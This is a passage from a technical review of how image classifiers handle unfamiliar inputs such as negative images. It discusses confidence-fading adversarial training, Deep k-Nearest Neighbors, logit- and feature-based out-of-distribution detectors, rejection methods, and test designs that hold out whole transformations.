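On CIFAR-10 pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions, 8.5% of the fading network's answers were wrong, compared with 12.3% for ordinary training and 16.2% for standard adversarial training. These figures exclude the pictures each network rejected. For some kinds of noise, the fading network rejected every picture, and its error on those kinds was counted as zero.

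Neither collection of corrupted pictures includes plain negatives. The MNIST version has a corruption called "stripe" that inverts part of the digit, but an average over all the corruptions doesn't show how a network did on "stripe".

### Whether the fade should reach a negative

The best reason to expect low confidence on negatives comes from a test on inputs far from any training picture. Stutz and colleagues started with random noise and searched nearby for the image that made the network most confident. With fading, none of these images passed the confidence threshold on any of the three datasets, whereas between 75% and 100% passed with standard adversarial training.

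The training target applies only within the bound. If a two-class linear classifier's margin falls from 4 to 0 over a distance of ε, it reaches −4 at 2ε, where the classifier is as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one. A network with several layers can keep its confidence low beyond the bound, and the long flat part of the target encourages this, but the training loss doesn't require it. The CIFAR-10 result at double the bound shows that such a network can fail even close to the bound, although an attacker had searched for those failures, whereas a negative is made without a search.

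The direction of the change matters too. If we move a picture x a fraction s of the way to its negative, we get

x + s(1 − 2x) = (1 − 2s)x + s,

which is the same picture with less contrast. At s = 0.03, the CIFAR-10 bound, it still has 94% of its contrast. Stutz and colleagues varied the contrast of their CIFAR-10 and SVHN training pictures, and ordinary pictures kept their full labels when they did. The networks therefore learned to stay confident at the start of the path to the negative. The fade that they learned lies in other directions, the ones that most increase the probability of a wrong class.

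Noisy pictures are also a poor substitute for negatives. Among corrupted pictures, the fading network's most striking results were on those with noise, which resembles the attacks used in its training. On the other corruptions, it was only slightly better than standard adversarial training. A negative has no added noise, and its edges are as strong as the original's, so a network that rejects all noisy pictures could still classify it confidently. This would be easy to check because the trained networks are public.

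### Looking for support in the training data

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, left the training alone and changed how a trained network makes its predictions. Their method checks whether the training data support an answer at every layer of the network:

1. Run the new picture through the network and record the output of each layer.
2. In each layer, find the k training pictures with the most similar outputs. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, and k was 75.
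3. For each class j, count the neighbours in all layers whose label is not j. This count is called the nonconformity of the picture with class j.
4. Make the same count for a set of held-out pictures, using their true labels. The score p_j is the share of held-out pictures whose count is at least as high as the new picture's count for class j.

The answer is the class with the highest p_j, and that highest score is its credibility.

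Suppose a network has three layers and k is 5, so a new picture has 15 neighbours. Nine are ships, four are trucks and two are planes. For ten held-out pictures, the counts are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 12.

| Class | Neighbours with another label | Held-out counts at least as high | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 6 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| Truck | 11 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| Plane | 13 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

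The method predicts "ship" because most of the neighbours are ships. The prediction has a credibility of 0.2, since eight of the ten held-out pictures had stronger support for their labels.

The method hardly affected accuracy on ordinary pictures, which was 99.1% on MNIST compared with 99.2% for the network alone. Papernot and McDaniel also tested it on pictures of new classes and on known digits rotated by 45 degrees:

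| Network trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Average softmax confidence | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated MNIST digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

They concluded that credibility is better calibrated than softmax confidence on unfamiliar inputs. The averages don't show this, because the two scores use different scales. On ordinary test pictures, softmax confidence was nearly always above 0.8, while credibility was spread over the whole range. Dividing every softmax confidence by five would also give low averages, but it wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

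The comparison with held-out pictures makes it easy to choose a threshold. If new ordinary pictures come from the same source as the held-out ones, withholding answers with a credibility below 0.1 should withhold at most about 10% of the answers on them. The number of rotated digits this threshold would withhold is missing. Their average credibility is 0.09, so as many as 90% of them could still pass.

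The method's weakness on negatives is that it counts the neighbours' labels but ignores their distance from the input. Every training digit may be very unlike a negative digit, but the search still returns 75 of them in each layer. If their labels disagree, credibility will be low, as it should be. If the white background makes the negative resemble one class more than the others, such as thick zeros, the neighbours may agree and give a wrong answer high credibility. Neighbours are less likely to agree by accident across several layers than in one, so the method might still do better than softmax.

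The neighbours would at least help to explain an error. A tester could look at them layer by layer and see where negative images of ships began to have trucks as neighbours.

### Attacks on the neighbour search

Papernot and McDaniel attacked their own method by altering a picture until its first-layer output resembled that of a picture from another class. The attack changed the method's answer for 19.6% of MNIST digits at an L∞ bound of 0.3 and for 70.0% of house numbers at a bound of 0.1. They argued that many of the altered pictures had become ambiguous to people as well, or had visibly turned into the other digit.

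In 2019, Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner published a stronger attack in *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. A tiny change to a picture usually leaves the number of neighbours with a given label the same, so an attacker can't use the gradient of that count. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the count with a smooth function of the distances to selected training pictures. They could then use gradient descent to move a picture gradually towards neighbours from the wrong class. This worked significantly better than earlier attacks on the method, so the first results had made it look more robust than it was.

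The attack matters less for negatives that occur by accident, because nobody has adjusted them to suit the neighbour search.

### Detectors based on logits

A separate detector leaves the classifier's answer alone and computes another score to decide whether to accept the picture. One widely used score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the energy score. In its simplest form, with the sign chosen so that familiar pictures score high, it is

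S(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k),

where z_k is the logit of class k. Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, but this score doesn't. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a score of 4.17. Logits of −6, −8 and −9 give exactly the same probabilities but a score of −5.83, so a detector could reject the second picture for lack of evidence.

The energy score could help detect errors on negatives, as in this example with a linear classifier. If negation turns each logit z_k into −z_k, and the original has logits of 7 for the right class, −5 for one wrong class and 0 for the other eight, the classifier assigns the negative to that wrong class with a softmax confidence of 0.949. The energy score is 7.0 for the original and 5.1 for the negative, so a threshold of 6 would flag the negative despite its high softmax confidence.

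However, negation may also add the same constant to every logit. Softmax cancels the constant, but the energy score rises by that amount. With a constant of 5, the negative would score 10.1 and look more familiar than the original.

### Detectors based on features

*CAMEO* (2026), a framework for diagnosing skin conditions, includes a detector based on the network's internal features. It uses 1,500 training pictures to find the 64 directions in which the features vary most. For a new picture, it then measures how much of the difference from the average feature list μ lies in those directions. In its usual form, this score is

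R² = ‖V(f − μ)‖² / ‖f − μ‖²,

where f is the picture's feature list and V picks out the chosen directions. If the difference is (3, 4) and only the first direction is familiar, R² is 9/25, or 0.36. The threshold was 0.9426, which accepts 95% of held-out pictures from the original source. The same score also serves to check whether artificially recoloured skin pictures still look realistic to the network.

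R² doesn't depend on the direction's sign, so if negation reversed every feature around its average, turning f − μ into −(f − μ), the original and the negative would have the same score. ReLU networks don't reverse their features this precisely, but the example shows that a very different picture can still score as familiar.

The Mahalanobis score, another common choice, has the same symmetry. It squares the difference along each direction, divides by the variance of the training pictures in that direction, and sums the results. Kinds of change that were common in training therefore count for less. For example, a difference of 2 adds 16 to the sum where the variance is 0.25, but only 1 where the variance is 4.

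This discounting can make detection depend on a mark's colour. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on pictures with unfamiliar marks, such as ink on photographs of skin. Most detectors found a mark more easily when its colour resembled that of the object the classifier had learned to rely on. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. On skin pictures, the average AUROC was 7.1 points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones with detectors based on features, and 1.5 points lower with those based on the classifier's output.

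In one experiment, researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which are bright on chest X-rays, then added small squares to new X-rays. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training pictures and trained new networks, the score detected dark squares better. How well a detector picks up a change in brightness can therefore depend on the brightness of the object the network was trained to recognise.

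Negatives may be easier for these detectors to catch than a small black mark, because a negative changes nearly every pixel. The squares covered only 1% of the picture, and Anthony and colleagues left out colour charts that covered 10% or more of a skin picture because detectors found them easily in any colour.

### How recent detectors treat changed appearance

Anthony and colleagues count images of known classes with unfamiliar marks as out-of-distribution, partly because the marks can reduce accuracy. Purple ink lowered their skin classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. By contrast, *COOkeD* (2025), which combines several classifiers, treats images of known classes with a changed appearance as in-distribution. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the choice depend on the application.

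*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* tuned detectors on new classes and then tested them on changed inputs, including adversarial attacks and synthetic pictures. The paper's own method transferred well to these inputs, but neither the attacks nor the synthetic pictures are much like negative images.

Scores for altered images of known classes also tend to overlap with scores for new classes. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* found that changes in style and quality spread out the scores of known classes and moved some closer to those of new ones. If a recognizable negative image and a new object get the same score, no single threshold can accept the first and reject the second.

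Some detectors also alter the network's internal activity so that the score better separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. This could change how the network classifies images. In tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that accuracy stayed about the same on average. One version considerably improved accuracy on images with altered contrast but did worse on other corruptions.

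### Inputs optimised to get past a detector

In 2019, Vikash Sehwag and colleagues reported that attackers can get past detectors by making small changes to an out-of-distribution picture. They tested 11 networks trained on three datasets. Detectors that worked on unaltered out-of-distribution pictures failed on the altered ones.

A detector can look much stronger than it is if the attack optimises something other than the detector's score. Stutz and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis detector on their images generated from noise, and only 2.4% got past it on CIFAR-10. But they had optimised the images to raise the classifier's confidence, not the detector's score. Against ordinary L∞ attacks on the same dataset, the detector had a thresholded robust error of 94.1%.

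A detector could flag every negative image and still be easy for an attacker to fool with small optimised changes. In principle, a detector that resists those changes could also miss negatives.

### Classifiers trained to reject

Other researchers have trained the classifier and its rule for rejecting inputs together. In 2021, Tianyu Pang and colleagues proposed adding an output that estimates the probability the network gives to the true class. Among answers with confidence above one half, an exact estimate would separate all the right ones from all the wrong ones. The true class has a probability above one half when the answer is right and below one half when it is wrong, because the probabilities add up to 1.

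The network isn't given the true class of a new picture, so it has to learn the estimate from its training data. The extra output may be as unreliable on a negative as the confidence it is supposed to correct. Pang and colleagues tested the method on adversarial and corrupted pictures from the CIFAR datasets.

In 2023, Jiefeng Chen and colleagues argued in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that the penalty for rejecting a picture should depend on how much it has changed. The penalty is high for a slightly altered picture, because the classifier should have recognised it, and falls as the change grows. A negative is usually far from the original in L∞ distance, so rejecting it would carry one of the lowest penalties, even when people can recognise it easily.

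One method rejects a picture if a small change would alter the classifier's answer. This catches pictures near the boundary between two classes. In a linear classifier with K = 0, however, a negative is exactly as far from the boundary as the original, on the other side, so the rule would accept both or reject both.

Florian Tramèr showed in 2021 that rejecting attacked pictures is nearly as hard as classifying them. Suppose a classifier labels every clean picture correctly and, when a picture is changed by up to ε, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Given a picture changed by up to ε/2, one could search all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the classifier accepts. The search always succeeds because the clean original is among them. Any accepted picture is within ε of the original, so its label is correct, and using that label gives a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2.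 The search is far too slow to use, but the argument counts against the idea that giving low confidence is always much easier than giving the right label.

A classifier that withholds its answers on negatives can be made to recognise them by negating each picture it rejects and running the classifier again. Negating a negative restores the original picture, so if the classifier answers all ordinary pictures correctly and never gives a wrong answer on a negative, it will classify every negative correctly. The method needs one extra run for each rejected picture, and it also gives pictures of new classes a second chance to produce a confident wrong answer.

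### Why training on negatives spoils the test

A method can do well on negative images without helping on other unfamiliar inputs. MNIST images have an average brightness of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their negatives average about 0.87. A rule that rejects any image with an average above 0.5 would prevent nearly all confident errors on negative digits and reject almost no ordinary ones. It would not help with digits rotated by 45 degrees, because rotation barely changes the average.

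A network trained to have low confidence on negatives could learn much the same rule. Outlier Exposure, one of the methods that Anthony and colleagues tested, trains a network to give low confidence to a collection of unrelated pictures. If that collection included negatives, a low failure rate on new negatives would show that the network had learned to spot them, but not how it treats a change that nobody thought to include.

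Training on negatives with their correct labels causes the same problem. Keeping the negatives of some classes out of training isn't enough to avoid it, because a network can learn to recognise negatives of a class it has seen only in ordinary pictures.

### Held-out transformations

To measure confidence on unfamiliar inputs, the tester has to hold out a whole kind of change, not just some of the pictures. One way to do this is:

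1. Group transformations by what they change, such as brightness order, hue, position, or sharpness and noise.
2. Choose one group for testing, and remove everything in it from training and from the choice of settings.
3. Set the confidence threshold on ordinary pictures, then measure the failure rate on the held-out group.
4. Retrain from the start with a different group held out, and repeat.

Closely related transformations have to be held out together. If negation is held out, solarisation should be too, because it reverses the brighter part of the picture. Otherwise the network could learn most of how to handle negatives from solarised images.

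Suppose a method fails on 1% of negatives when its training includes them and on 30% when it doesn't. If a system's only likely problem is an inverted image file, 1% is the right figure, but 30% is a better guide to how often the method will fail on changes that the engineers haven't anticipated.

Stutz and colleagues came close to this design by training only on L∞ attacks and testing on many others. But they chose ρ = 10 partly because it worked better on the unseen attacks, so those attacks influenced the method. Because this choice set only one number, the bias is probably small. A stricter test would have used one set of unseen attacks to choose ρ and another for the final results.

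Holding out a transformation is much harder with large pretrained networks. Anthony and colleagues left such networks out of their study because the networks had probably been trained on the test collections or similar pictures. One solution is to invent the transformation after training. For example, the tester could draw a random curve that maps each brightness level to a new one, apply it to every test picture, and have people check that the objects are still recognisable.

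Holding out several transformations is also better than collecting more pictures of one. Ten thousand negatives give a precise failure rate for negation but don't show how much the rate varies between transformations. If a classifier fails on 2% of negatives, 5% of rotated pictures and 60% of randomly recoloured ones, the average of about 22% is not close to any of the three rates, so the tester should report each one separately.
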